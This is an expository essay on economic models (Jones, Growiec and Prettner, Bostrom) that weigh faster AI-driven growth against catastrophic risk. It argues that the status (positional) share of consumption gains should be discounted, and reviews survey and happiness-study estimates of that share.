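# Discounting the status share of AI-driven growth when weighing speed against catastrophic risk

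## How economic models weigh faster AI growth against catastrophe

Advanced artificial intelligence could make economies grow several times faster. It could also cause a catastrophe, in the worst case human extinction. Economists have built models that measure both outcomes by their effect on human welfare, which lets them estimate how much risk the faster growth is worth. These models usually count every unit of extra consumption as a gain. But part of what people gain from consuming more is higher status relative to others, and that part cancels out when everyone's consumption rises together. Discounting the status share of growth means subtracting that part before weighing growth against risk.

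The correction changes models that already exist, so the models come first. They rest on a few ideas from welfare economics.

### Utility, curvature and the value of a year of life

Utility measures how good a year of someone's life is. In growth models it depends on consumption, c, which is everything the person buys and uses that year. Marginal utility, u′(c), is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. It falls as people get richer, so an extra thousand dollars matters more to someone living on ten thousand a year than to someone living on a hundred thousand.

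Curvature, written γ (gamma), measures how fast marginal utility falls as consumption rises. In the standard formula, marginal utility equals 1/c^γ, where c is consumption. If consumption doubles, marginal utility drops to a half when γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), a quarter when γ = 2 and an eighth when γ = 3.

Most of the results below depend on this difference. If average American consumption today equals 1, then under logarithmic utility, doubling consumption to 2 adds about 0.69 units of utility, and each further doubling adds the same amount. With γ = 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125, and even infinite consumption would add only 1 unit in total. Utility has an upper limit whenever γ is above 1.

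To compare consumption with survival, economists also need a price for life. The value of a year of life is

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

The numerator of v is the utility of a year of life, with death set at zero. The denominator converts that utility into years of consumption, valued at the person's current marginal utility. If v is 6, a year of life is worth six years of consumption.

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, built the two models that are the usual starting point for this question. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) values the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million. That is $250,000 per year of life, or roughly six times annual American consumption per person, which is about $40,000. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) explains that the $10 million is a policy convention, since American agencies routinely use that much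 or more when they write safety rules. It implies that an average American would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of dying.

Setting v = 6 determines how much better life could get. The utility formula contains a constant, ū, which makes being alive better than being dead, and Jones picks ū so that v equals 6 today. With γ = 2, that requires ū = 7, so utility is 7 − 1/c. A year of life today has a utility of 6 and the ceiling is 7, so infinite wealth would improve an average American year by one sixth. With γ = 3, the ceiling is 6.5, and infinite wealth would add only a twelfth.

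### Running AI for a chosen number of years

In the first of the two models, society decides how long to run a powerful AI. Each year of running raises consumption at the rate g and carries a probability δ of ending the world. After T years consumption per person has grown to c₀e^(gT), where c₀ is today's level, and the chance that humanity is still there is e^(−δT). The model then takes a shortcut: all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and if people survive they consume the new amount forever. Expected welfare is therefore proportional to

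e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

Population size and the rate at which society discounts the future only scale this expression up or down, so they don't affect the decision.

Now consider running the AI for one more year. Consumption rises by a fraction g, which is worth g × c × u′(c) in utility. Against that stands a probability δ of losing everything, which costs δ × u(c). Dividing both by u′(c) × c puts them in years of consumption: the gain is g and the expected loss is δ × v(c). It pays to continue while g exceeds δ × v(c), and to stop when

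v(c) = g/δ.

Jones calls g/δ the AI benefit-cost ratio. The rule has a stopping point because v rises with consumption. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them but staying alive matters just as much, so the same yearly risk becomes harder to justify.

Jones assumes that AI delivers growth of 10 percent a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years, and admits that this gives AI the benefit of the doubt. To show how the trade-off behaves, he uses a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent in one case and 2 percent in the other, and describes both values as made up.

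If AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, its benefit-cost ratio is 10. The value of a year of life, v, starts at 6 years of consumption. An extra year of AI initially brings a gain of 0.10 years of consumption and an expected loss of 0.06, so the AI is worth starting and should run until v reaches 10. Under logarithmic utility, v equals 6 + log c, where c is consumption relative to today's, so v reaches 10 when consumption is about 55 times today's level. At 10 percent growth that takes 40 years, and the extinction risk over that period adds up to 33 percent. A planner with logarithmic utility would therefore accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction for an increase in consumption about three times as large as the 18-fold rise in American income per person since 1870.

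With γ = 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which rises linearly with consumption. It reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 percent above today's level, so the AI runs for four and a half years and the total risk is 4 percent. With γ = 3, the AI runs for 2.4 years and the total risk is 2 percent. For the same growth and the same yearly danger, the acceptable total risk can be eight times larger under one utility function than under another, even though both functions are ordinary choices in economics.

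At a yearly risk of 2 percent, the AI should never run, whatever the curvature γ. The expected loss from the first year is 2 percent of 6, or 0.12 years of consumption, which exceeds the gain of 0.10. The break-even risk is g/v, where v is the value of a year of life, here 10/6 or about 1.7 percent a year. γ affects only how long the AI should run when the risk is below that level. The optimal run shortens quickly between the two tabulated cases. At δ = 1.5 percent, the same rule gives a run of just under seven years and a total risk of about 10 percent under logarithmic utility, and a run of less than a year with γ = 2.

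The value v = 6 deserves some suspicion, because updating a consumption statistic is enough to change the first model's result. By 2025 Jones was using a newer consumption figure, $56,000 per person in 2023, with the same $10 million value of life. A remaining life is then worth about 180 years of consumption, or 4.5 years of consumption for each of 40 remaining years. With v = 4.5 and a yearly risk of 2 percent, a planner with logarithmic utility would run AI for five years instead of never running it.

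People at different incomes would also disagree. If γ = 2 and everyone shares the same utility function, someone living on half the American average has a v of 2.5, and someone living on twice the average has a v of 13. At a benefit-cost ratio of 10, the poorer person wants the AI switched on and the richer one does not. Jones makes the same point about poor countries, where many people would accept larger gambles to reach much higher living standards.

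### A single gamble

The second model drops the year-by-year danger and treats AI as one bet. Society either adopts the technology or does without it. If it adopts, everyone dies at once with probability δ. If they survive, growth is faster for good. The question becomes how large δ may be before the bet stops being worth it, and the answer is the risk cutoff:

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI, if it goes well).

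Welfare here is the discounted sum of everyone's utility over time. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows at 10 percent a year. The value of a year of life again starts at 6. The discount rate, net of births, is 1 percent. Together with mortality, it makes utility count for 2 percent less with each year of delay.

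When γ = 2, a life permanently at the ceiling of 7, discounted at 2 percent, would be worth 7/0.02 = 350. Actual welfare is lower because people start below the ceiling and take time to approach it. The shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25 at 2 percent growth and 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or about 8, at 10 percent growth. Welfare is therefore 325 without AI and about 342 with it. Growing five times as fast forever raises welfare by only about 5 percent, so the cutoff is 4.9 percent.

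Logarithmic utility has no upper bound, and the same acceleration raises welfare by more than half. Jones approximates the logarithmic case with γ = 1.01 and finds a cutoff of 35 percent, compared with 1.9 percent when γ = 3.

The model can also take growth to its limit. In the singularity case AI delivers infinite consumption immediately, and in a further variant AI also cures enough disease to halve mortality, from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, so that people live 200 years on average. These are the cutoffs Jones reports:

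| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With γ = 2, going from 10 percent growth to infinite consumption moves the cutoff by only about two percentage points, because the singularity just removes the remaining shortfall of 8 in the sum above. Stanford GSB Insights (2024) quotes Jones as saying that growth of 10 percent a year "would be just as good as a singularity". This is true, or nearly true, when utility has a ceiling, but it is far from true in the top row. With γ at 1 or below, the cutoff for a singularity is 100 percent, so any chance of survival would justify the bet. Jones finds that unappealing and treats it as a reason to prefer γ above 1, as much of the economics literature does.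 That is a fair reason, but it means choosing the utility function partly for the conclusion it leads to.

With γ = 2, halving mortality raises the cutoff from 4.9 to 29 percent. Each extra year of life is worth about as much as the last, while extra consumption adds less and less utility. Extinction would also take away years of life, so the gain and the loss are in the same units. Jones illustrates this with a world where a fixed number of people are born each year, everyone lives equally long and nobody discounts the future. Doubling the length of life would double total welfare, so a planner who adds up utilities would accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction to achieve it.

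Placing more weight on the future lowers the risk cutoff if AI only speeds growth, but raises it if AI also reduces mortality. When Jones lowers the net discount rate from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, the singularity cutoff at γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because a longer stretch of future is at stake. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the cutoff from 30 to 91 percent. Whether the models support caution therefore depends on what they assume about medicine.

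The models are deliberately simple. They give society no option to spend money on safety or to wait until the risk has fallen. They also treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many would consider extinction far worse, and accounting for that would lower the cutoffs. The journal version of *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) asks under what conditions society should continue with AI and under what conditions it should stop. The cutoffs are best read as similarly conditional, showing how much risk would be acceptable if utility took a particular form.

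### Other models of the same trade-off

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner compare a world growing at 1.75 percent a year with one in which AI takes over economic decisions and growth reaches as much as 40 percent. P(doom) is an informal name for the probability that AI wipes out humanity. At 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, the immediate extinction risk worth accepting is 45 percent under logarithmic utility, 0.28 percent at a utility curvature of 1.5, and about 0.001 percent at a curvature of 2.

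Growiec and Prettner's cutoff falls as curvature rises, as it does for Jones, but it falls much further. At a curvature of 2 it is several thousand times lower than Jones's, even though the growth on offer is three times as fast. The gap comes from how they value life. Instead of fitting utility to a measured value of life, they set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, which then determines the value of life. Their tabulated cutoffs imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level. At a curvature of 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones. At 1.5 it is worth about 430, and under logarithmic utility about 11. Higher curvature therefore shrinks the benefit of growth, as it does for Jones, but in their model it also greatly raises the value of life. Their finding that curvature matters holds up well, but their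 cutoffs of thousandths of a percent mainly reflect where they set utility to zero.

They also ask what people would pay to remove the risk. Under logarithmic utility, with the same growth and discounting, people would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, indefinitely, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. Jones considers only the interests of people already alive and gets smaller but still striking numbers. If the risk over the next decade is 1 percent and spending can remove half of it, optimal safety spending is 15.8 percent of GDP.

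Models from 2026 tend to focus on the pace of AI development. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) keeps the structure of a gamble but counts years of life for people now living instead of consumption. If they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, launching immediately lengthens expected life as long as the risk of annihilation is below 97 percent. Later versions of the model let safety improve with waiting, discount the future and weight years by their quality. Bostrom also applies a mild curvature of 0.26 to quality-adjusted years of life, which makes the recommended waits longer and the risk at launch somewhat lower. The high tolerance for risk comes from longer lives, as in the mortality columns of the table above, but the assumed gain is much larger.

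In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger AI and research on safety. In one scenario, development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If the laboratory does safety research first and then follows the original development path, the chance falls to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. Gan reports the risk and the lost services separately and does not judge whether the trade is worthwhile. That judgment requires an exchange rate between consumption and survival, which v supplies.

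Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticize older, static models in *Existential Risk and Growth* for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe, even though dangerous technologies already exist.

### Whose consumption counts

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) observes that work on growth and risk defines its social goal only as consumption, aggregate utility or survival, which leaves open much of what would make life after advanced AI worth having. This work also has a narrower gap in how it treats consumption.

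In both of Jones's models, utility u(c) depends only on a person's own consumption, c. Other people enter only through their number, which multiplies the total. With γ = 2, the 57 percent rise in consumption from the first model adds 0.36 units to a yearly utility of 6. A person gains the same 0.36 whether only their own consumption rises by 57 percent or the whole country's does.

Growth in these models raises everyone's consumption together. In Jones's model, every survivor has the same consumption, so AI growth puts nobody ahead of anyone else. If people value consumption partly because it puts them ahead of others, the growth side of the rule v(c) = g/δ includes a gain that nobody receives.

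## What the positional share is and why it cancels

Ana and Ben are neighbours with the same income, and each compares their life only with the other's. Each would value a raise at 100 if the other got none. Of that 100, 60 comes from what the money buys, such as a warmer house and better food, and 40 comes from living better than the neighbour.

If only Ana gets a raise, she gains 100 and Ben loses 40, because he has fallen behind her. If Ben then gets the same raise, he gains 100 and Ana loses the 40 she had gained in status. Both end up 60 better off. An economist who asked each of them what a raise was worth would have predicted a total gain of 200, but the actual total is 120.

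The result is the same with more people. In a town of 10,000, each resident loses almost nothing when one other person gets a raise, but loses 40 in total when all 10,000 get one.

The positional share, α (alpha), is the fraction of the benefit from extra consumption that comes from standing higher relative to others. Here it is 0.4, so a raise worth 100 to someone who gains alone (its private value) is worth 60 per person when everyone gains (its social value).

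### The definition

Let c be a person's own consumption and z the average consumption of their reference group, the people they compare themselves with. Relative consumption, R, rises with c and falls with z. Utility depends on both c and R, so one more unit of consumption helps in two ways. It adds utility directly, by an amount A, and it adds a further amount B by raising R. The positional share is

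α = B / (A + B).

*How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2001) defines the positional share as the fraction of the benefit from the last dollar spent that comes from higher relative consumption. Economists usually call it the degree of positionality, α. If α is 0, only absolute consumption matters, as in Jones's models, and if α is 1, only relative consumption matters, so growth that everyone shares adds nothing.

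When everyone receives the extra unit, c and z rise together and R stays where it was. B drops out and A remains, which gives

social value = (1 − α) × private value.

In *Discounting and Relative Consumption*, Johansson-Stenman and Sterner (2013) derive this result while studying how to value the distant benefits of climate policy. They also show that a constant α does not change the trade-off between consuming now and later, because the same fraction of each is lost to status. The correction matters when consumption competes with something people value mainly for its own sake, which in the decision about AI is staying alive.

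### Difference and ratio comparisons

Economists usually write relative consumption into utility in one of two ways:

- difference comparison: U = f(c − αz)
- ratio comparison: U = f(c / z^α)

In both, f is an increasing function whose shape sets the curvature. In the first, people care about their own consumption minus a fraction of the average, and in the second, about their own consumption divided by a power of the average.

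Suppose α = 0.4 and everyone consumes 100. Under the difference comparison, c − αz is 60 for each person. If only one person's consumption rises to 101, their value rises to 61, a gain of 1. If everyone's consumption rises to 101, each person's value rises to 101 − 40.4 = 60.6, a gain of 0.6. Under the ratio comparison, c / z^α rises by 1 percent for a person who alone consumes 1 percent more, but by about 0.6 percent if everyone does. Under both comparisons, the shared gain is worth 1 − α of the private one.

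The two forms can give slightly different values of α for the same person. Alpizar and colleagues describe a choice between earning $2,500 a month where the average is $3,000 and earning $2,040 where the average is $2,000. Someone who finds the two equally good would give up $460 of income to live where the average is $1,000 lower. The difference comparison gives α = 460/1,000 = 0.46, and the ratio comparison gives 0.50.

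For large gains the gap widens, and AI growth could be very large. With logarithmic f and α = 0.4, a shared gain is worth these fractions of the same gain enjoyed alone:

| Size of the gain | Ratio comparison | Difference comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 60% |
| Doubling | 60% | 71% |
| Tenfold | 60% | 83% |

Under the difference comparison, a person who becomes ten times richer alone goes from 60 to 960 on the scale c − αz. If everyone becomes ten times richer, each person goes from 60 to 600. Logarithmic utility rises more slowly at higher values, so the extra 360 from getting richer alone adds relatively little. The rule that a shared gain is worth 1 − α of a private one is therefore exact only for small gains, or when utility is logarithmic and people compare by ratios.

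Relative consumption also affects curvature. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner distinguish the curvature for a person's private gambles from the curvature for a gamble taken on behalf of a whole generation. With α = 0.5, a private curvature of 2 corresponds to a shared curvature of 1 under the difference comparison and 1.5 under the ratio comparison. Estimates of γ from people's private choices may therefore overstate how fast the benefits of shared growth diminish.

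Researchers have not settled which form describes people better. Alpizar and colleagues report that the ratio form did better in one simple earlier test, and calculate their own results using both forms.

### From Veblen to Frank

The idea is much older than the formula. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), Veblen argued that people accumulate wealth mainly to rank above others, and that "no general increase of the community's wealth" could come close to satisfying that desire, since not everyone can be ahead of everyone else. He also mentioned comfort, security and the power that wealth brings as motives, so in modern terms his α is high but below 1.

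McCormick (2018), in *James Duesenberry as a practitioner of behavioral economics*, recounts how in 1949 the economist James Duesenberry used comparison to explain a puzzle about saving. At any given time, rich families save a larger fraction of their income than poor ones, yet when a whole country gets richer, the fraction it saves stays about the same. Duesenberry proposed that people feel pressure to spend when they see others with better things. If everyone's income doubles, a poor family still sees mostly people who have more, so the pressure to spend is as strong as before.

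This is the same cancellation in behaviour, but it is only indirect evidence about welfare, because a family can respond to its neighbours' spending without becoming much less happy. Economists later dropped Duesenberry's theory in favour of Milton Friedman's, in which people base their spending on their expected long-run income. McCormick argues that this was a mistake and that Duesenberry's theory fits the facts better.

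Fred Hirsch applied the idea to economic growth in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). In the chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, he argued that no amount of growth can satisfy the desire for distinction, exclusive access and leadership positions. The Harvard Crimson's review, *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), explained the argument with a crowd at a circus. If one man stands on tiptoe to see better and everyone else then does the same, he loses his advantage.

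Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell, pointed out in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005) that some kinds of consumption are more positional than others. He offers two choices. In the first, you can have a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000, or a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000. Most people choose the smaller house. In the second, you can have four weeks of vacation where others have six, or two weeks where others have one. Here most people choose the four weeks, even though others have more.

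Frank's main concern is that people spend too much on houses and too little on leisure, much as rival countries overspend on weapons. He notes that this waste would disappear if comparison mattered equally for all goods, meaning that α was the same for each. The status gains from shared growth would still cancel, however. If α were 0.4 for every good, people would divide their budgets sensibly, but shared growth would still be worth only 60 percent of its private value.

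### Goods in fixed supply and their prices

Hirsch and Frank meant different things by "positional goods", as Tyssedal (2025) shows in *What is a positional good?*. Hirsch's positional goods are those whose supply can hardly grow, such as old master paintings, land by the sea and top jobs. People may want them for reasons unrelated to rank. For example, someone may buy a house on the shore because they like swimming. Frank's are goods that people judge largely by comparison, and many are easy to produce. Frank (2008) gives the example of a job interview suit in *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?*. Suits are not scarce, but whether one looks good at an interview depends on what the other candidates wear.

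The two groups overlap. The best suit in the room belongs to both, because only one suit can be the best, and so do places in a queue. *Allocating Positional Goods* (2024) describes priority services that let customers pay to move ahead of others. Each sale pushes someone else back, so the service loses value as more people buy it, even if none of the buyers cares about status.

Hirsch described what happens when more people can afford a good in fixed supply. A quiet suburb may become crowded. Land goes to the highest bidder, so its price rises. Employers demand more years of education for top jobs, so applicants spend longer qualifying for the same number of posts.

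The price effect resembles the cancelling of status but should be treated separately. Suppose a town has 100 houses with a sea view and everyone's income doubles. The same families will probably end up in the same houses, at about twice the price. If only one other person had become rich, that person could have outbid one of the families. Part of the private value of a raise is therefore the power to outbid others, and shared growth cancels that too.

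Whether α includes this effect depends on how researchers measure α. Alpizar and colleagues told their respondents that prices and goods were the same in every society they compared, so their α leaves out bidding for scarce goods. Growth figures usually account for it separately, because they are adjusted for inflation. If the price index captures the higher cost of a sea view, paying more for the same view does not count as growth, and deducting it again would count one loss twice. An α estimated by comparing people in richer and poorer neighbourhoods may already include some of the price effect, because rich neighbours may push up rents as well as make people feel poorer.

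Hirsch expected status to account for a growing part of the benefits of consumption as societies got richer. *Are there social limits to growth?*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, argues that price changes could more than offset this tendency. Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, rejected a stronger claim, which he attributed to Hirsch, that growth only bids up the price of scarce goods. The argument for subtracting α does not depend on that claim, because it reduces the benefits of growth without treating them as zero.

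### Diminishing returns, adaptation and dislike of inequality

Diminishing marginal utility would exist even if people never compared themselves with others. A second bathroom is less useful than the first, whatever the neighbours have. This reduces the value of growth, but the models already include it through γ. Using the same evidence to set both γ and α can lead to double counting. For example, surveys in some countries have found that average happiness stayed roughly constant while incomes rose. A modeller could explain this with a high γ, so that extra consumption hardly matters, or with a high α, so that the gains cancel. A modeller who chose γ to explain the whole pattern and then also subtracted α would count the same trend twice.

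Adaptation means getting used to what one has. Veblen described it alongside status, observing that a new standard of wealth soon stops giving much more satisfaction than the old one did. Stutzer (2004), in *The role of income aspirations in individual happiness*, found both effects in survey data. People's income aspirations rise with their own income, which fits adaptation, and with the average income in their community, which fits comparison. Higher aspirations lower their satisfaction with life.

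Adaptation also makes growth less valuable, but it affects someone who gains alone just as much as someone who gains along with everyone else. Ana gets used to her warmer house whether or not Ben has one. Suppose a private raise is worth 100 at first and 70 after a few years, and status accounts for the same fraction, α, of its value both times. If α = 0.4, a shared raise is worth 42 after those few years. This calculation requires an α estimated from evidence that separates comparison from adaptation. If a study finds that growth had little lasting effect on happiness and attributes all of this to comparison, its α already includes adaptation, and deducting for adaptation again would count it twice.

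Disliking inequality is different from wanting to be ahead. To separate the two, Mageli (2021), in *Levels and Subjects*, offers three options: earning $2,000 a month where the average is $2,300, $1,700 where the average is $1,400, or $1,700 where the average is also $1,700. People who care only about their own income should choose the first, people who want to be ahead the second, and people who prefer equality the third. Without the third option, some people who simply dislike being below average might choose the second and look like status-seekers.

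The same person can dislike inequality and care about relative income. *Measuring Future Grandparents' Preferences for Equality and Relative Standing* (Johansson-Stenman, Carlsson and Daruvala, 2002) found that people were on average fairly averse to inequality and also cared strongly about relative income. If growth raises every income by the same percentage, the ratios between incomes do not change, so someone who measures inequality by those ratios has no reason to value the growth less. If AI made incomes more unequal, that would be an additional harm that α does not measure.

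### When the cancellation is complete

The positional share cancels fully only if people are similar, share a reference group and gain in equal proportion. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner assume that people are identical, so nobody is ahead before or after growth.

When incomes are unequal, it matters whether people compare their consumption with the average by difference or by ratio. Suppose two people consume 50 and 150, and both grow by 10 percent, so the average rises from 100 to 110. Under the difference comparison with α = 0.4, that rise offsets 4 of each person's gain. The poorer person gains 5 and keeps 1, while the richer one gains 15 and keeps 11. Together they still lose 40 percent of the gain, but the poorer person loses 80 percent. Under the ratio comparison, their relative positions stay the same, and each keeps about 60 percent of the percentage gain. Inequality also means that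 some people can lose when status competition is reduced. *Cardinal Sins?*, a paper on conspicuous consumption, shows that the allocation with the highest total welfare may leave the rich worse off than they were while competing.

Real reference groups are more complicated than a single national average. In one example in *Large Economies with Social Types* (2026), households compare themselves with people in a particular area and with a particular level of education, and no single ranking combines the two. The positional share still cancels if consumption rises by the same percentage everywhere, because every group's average then rises by that percentage too.

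The result changes when growth reaches only part of the reference group. *Positional preferences and efficiency in a dynamic economy* (Aronsson, Ghosh and Wendner, 2023) models people who compare themselves partly with foreigners. If α is 0.4 and a quarter of the comparison is with people abroad, growth in one country alone is worth 70 percent of its private value to its residents. They gain status relative to foreigners, who lose status if they compare themselves with the richer country. If consumption rises equally everywhere, growth is worth 60 percent of its private value.

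People may also compare themselves with what others had in the past. Suppose they use last year's average. If growth is 10 percent a year, everyone is always 10 percent above that standard, compared with 2 percent if growth is 2 percent. Under the difference comparison with α = 0.4, moving from the slower rate to the faster one raises c − αz by about 5 percent, on top of the usual gains from shared growth. This extra gain occurs only once, and people lose it if growth slows down.

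## How large the positional share is

Subtracting status hardly changes the value of growth if α is 0.1, but removes most of it if α is 0.8. Purchases cannot show which figure is closer to the truth, because each buyer takes other people's consumption as given. Someone who cares about average consumption can therefore buy exactly the same things as someone who ignores it.

Luttmer (2004) makes this point in *Neighbors as Negatives* and also explains why house prices are little help. Houses in rich areas would sell at a discount only if buyers foresaw that living among richer people would make them less happy, and experiments suggest that people are bad at predicting how they will feel. Someone who buys a small house in a wealthy neighbourhood may enjoy the address at first, without realising that they will soon compare their house with the bigger ones next door.

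To estimate the positional share, some economists ask people which of two imaginary societies they would prefer. Others ask people how happy they are and check whether the answers depend on what their neighbours earn. A few have studied what happens when people learn how their income ranks.

### Choosing between imaginary societies

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway ran the best-known early survey, *Is More Always Better?* (1998), at an American university. They asked whether people would rather earn $50,000 a year where others earn $25,000, or $100,000 where others earn $200,000. Someone who finds the two equally good would give up half their income to move from half the average to twice the average. Under the ratio comparison, this person's α is

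log(100/50) / log(200/25) = 1/3.

People who choose the smaller income have an α above one third, and the rest have an α below it. Alpizar and colleagues report that 48 percent chose the smaller income, so the median respondent had an α slightly below one third.

A single question only divides people into two groups, so to get an average, researchers ask each person a series of questions in which the sacrifice keeps growing. Johansson-Stenman and colleagues did this with Swedish students, who chose the society in which an imaginary grandchild would be most content. They used a grandchild to help students think beyond their current circumstances. The average α was about 0.35.

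Alpizar and colleagues repeated the exercise with 325 students in Costa Rica. In society A, the grandchild earned 300,000 colones a month, then about $1,000, and the average was 360,000. In society B, the average was 240,000, and the grandchild's income fell from 300,000 in the first question to 200,000 in the seventh. A student who chose society B at 285,000 but not at 270,000 had an α between 0.125 and 0.25. The mean α was 0.45 under the ratio comparison and 0.40 under the difference comparison.

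Few students had an α near the mean. About 44 percent had an α below 0.125, while 31 percent chose society B all seven times. Choosing B in the last question is puzzling, because the grandchild would earn 200,000 where the average is 240,000. That is five sixths of the average, the same ratio as in society A, but a third less money. Even someone who cared only about the ratio would have had no reason to prefer B. Another 22 percent chose society A every time. In the first question the grandchild earned the same in both societies, so these students preferred the grandchild to live among richer people.

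Alpizar and colleagues suggest that some of these students may have followed a simple rule to get through a tedious task, and that some may have wanted to see themselves as people who do, or don't, care about status. Without the students who gave the same answer seven times, the published counts imply a mean of about 0.30 under the ratio comparison. Excluding them all is probably too strict, since some people really do have extreme preferences, but it shows how much of the 0.45 depends on these students.

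If the split is real, it matters who gains from growth. A population would lose about the same total to cancellation whether everyone had an α of 0.45 or 45 percent of people had an α of 1 and the rest had an α of 0. In the second case, though, nearly half the people would gain nothing from shared growth.

The same students also made choices about particular goods, which the grandchild's employer would provide. These are the mean values under the ratio comparison, with and without the students who gave the same extreme answers for every good:

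| Good | All consistent answers | Without uniformly extreme answers |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Car | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Insurance | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Vacation | 0.41 | 0.38 |

Cars and houses had higher values, as expected for goods that others can see. Alpizar and colleagues were surprised that the values for vacation and insurance were as high as 0.41. They attribute this to the survey format, which makes every good equally visible. In everyday life, few people know how well insured their neighbours are, so the true α for insurance may be lower.

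These differences also affect the α for income, which is an average of the α values for the things people buy, weighted by the share of an extra unit of income they would spend on each. It can be close to 1 only if nearly all of that extra spending would go to things whose α is close to 1.

Other surveys find a similar ranking of goods but different levels of positionality. Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson (2007), in *Do You Enjoy Having More than Others?*, surveyed a random sample of Swedes instead of students. Income and cars were highly positional on average, while leisure and car safety were much less so, and the α for leisure may have been zero. Solnick and Hemenway asked Americans to choose between one week of vacation when others had none and two weeks when others had four, and only 20 percent chose the single week. In Costa Rica, about half of the students made the comparable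 choice.

In a later survey, published in 2005, Solnick and Hemenway found that health and safety were among the least positional things they asked about. The blog post *Mea Culpa* quotes this result and their finding that people compare pleasant things, such as restaurant meals, more than unpleasant ones, such as dental procedures.

The largest of these surveys points to a lower α for income. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, asked 1,552 people in Germany whether they would rather have €3,000 a month where others had €2,000, or €4,000 where others had €6,000. Someone indifferent between the two has an α of about 0.25. Only 32.8 percent chose the smaller income, compared with about half of the Costa Rican students at the same threshold. The German survey let people state no preference, which somewhat lowers the share choosing the smaller income.

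One survey question can only place the German mean of α between about 0.08 and 0.50. The lower figure assumes that everyone who chose the smaller income had an α just above 0.25 and everyone else had zero. The upper figure assumes an α of 1 for those who chose the smaller income and 0.25 for everyone else.

### Do the answers measure status?

A person might choose a lower income for reasons unrelated to status, such as thinking that a high salary means long hours or that a richer society would damage the environment. Behringer and colleagues tested several such explanations. They first asked how strongly people agreed with statements such as "I often compare my social recognition and popularity with other people." Those who compared themselves more were more likely to choose the smaller income with the higher relative position. The link was strongest for income and for a child's IQ, the two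 items with the largest shares of positional answers.

They then controlled for people's satisfaction with their income and leisure time, whether they believed that hard work brings success, and whether they thought that protecting the environment requires growth. The link with comparison barely changed for income. For leisure, it became too weak to distinguish from chance, and people who believed in hard work were more likely to choose the world with longer working hours. The income results therefore hold up better against these objections than the leisure results.

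People who were unhappy with their income did tend to choose the higher one, and Behringer and colleagues conclude that the survey probably understates how positional income is. This doesn't follow if α is the share of the benefit that comes from status. When someone badly needs money, the direct benefit of having more is large, so status accounts for a smaller share of the total. These people's answers reflect a low α and don't need correcting.

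The German study did not test whether people chose a world because it was fairer. They had some reason to, because the income gap between the respondent and others is €1,000 in one world and €2,000 in the other, although the ratio is the same. In *With whom, and about what, do we compare?*, Mageli, Mannberg and Heen (2021) allowed for this motive by including an equal-income option like the one Mageli used in *Levels and Subjects*.

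Whether people care about relative income because of status or fairness often makes no difference to the value of growth. Suppose a man earns less than his colleagues and thinks this is unfair. A raise for him alone would please him partly because it narrows the gap. If everyone gets the same percentage raise, he is proportionally as far behind as before, so he doesn't get that part of the benefit, just as he wouldn't if he cared about status. Fairness would distort α mainly if respondents ignored their instructions and chose the society they thought best for everybody.

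*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues more broadly that survey answers depend on how the survey is designed and what respondents know, and that people's actual choices show them pursuing real income. The complaint about survey design has some force, given the students in Costa Rica who gave up a third of the grandchild's income for nothing. The appeal to actual choices is weaker, because a worker would take the job that pays more whether they wanted to get ahead of others or buy a better kitchen.

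Even a perfect survey of this kind would show only what people expect to make them content. If they underestimate how much a richer neighbour will bother them, the α estimated from their choices will be lower than the α that matches their actual experience.

### Happiness and the neighbours' income

Surveys of happiness avoid the problem of prediction, because people report how they feel in the situation they are actually in. Researchers take people's happiness, their income c and the average income z of those around them, and fit an equation of the form

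happiness = a × log c − b × log z + other factors.

Here a measures how much happier people are when only their own income is higher, and b measures how much less happy they are when only other people's income is higher. If everyone's income rises by the same percentage, happiness rises in proportion to a − b instead of a. The fraction of the gain lost is b/a, which equals α under the ratio comparison with logarithmic utility.

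In *Well-Being over Time in Britain and the USA* (2004), the economists David Blanchflower and Andrew Oswald compared Americans' incomes with the average in their state. Their results imply an α of about 0.4.

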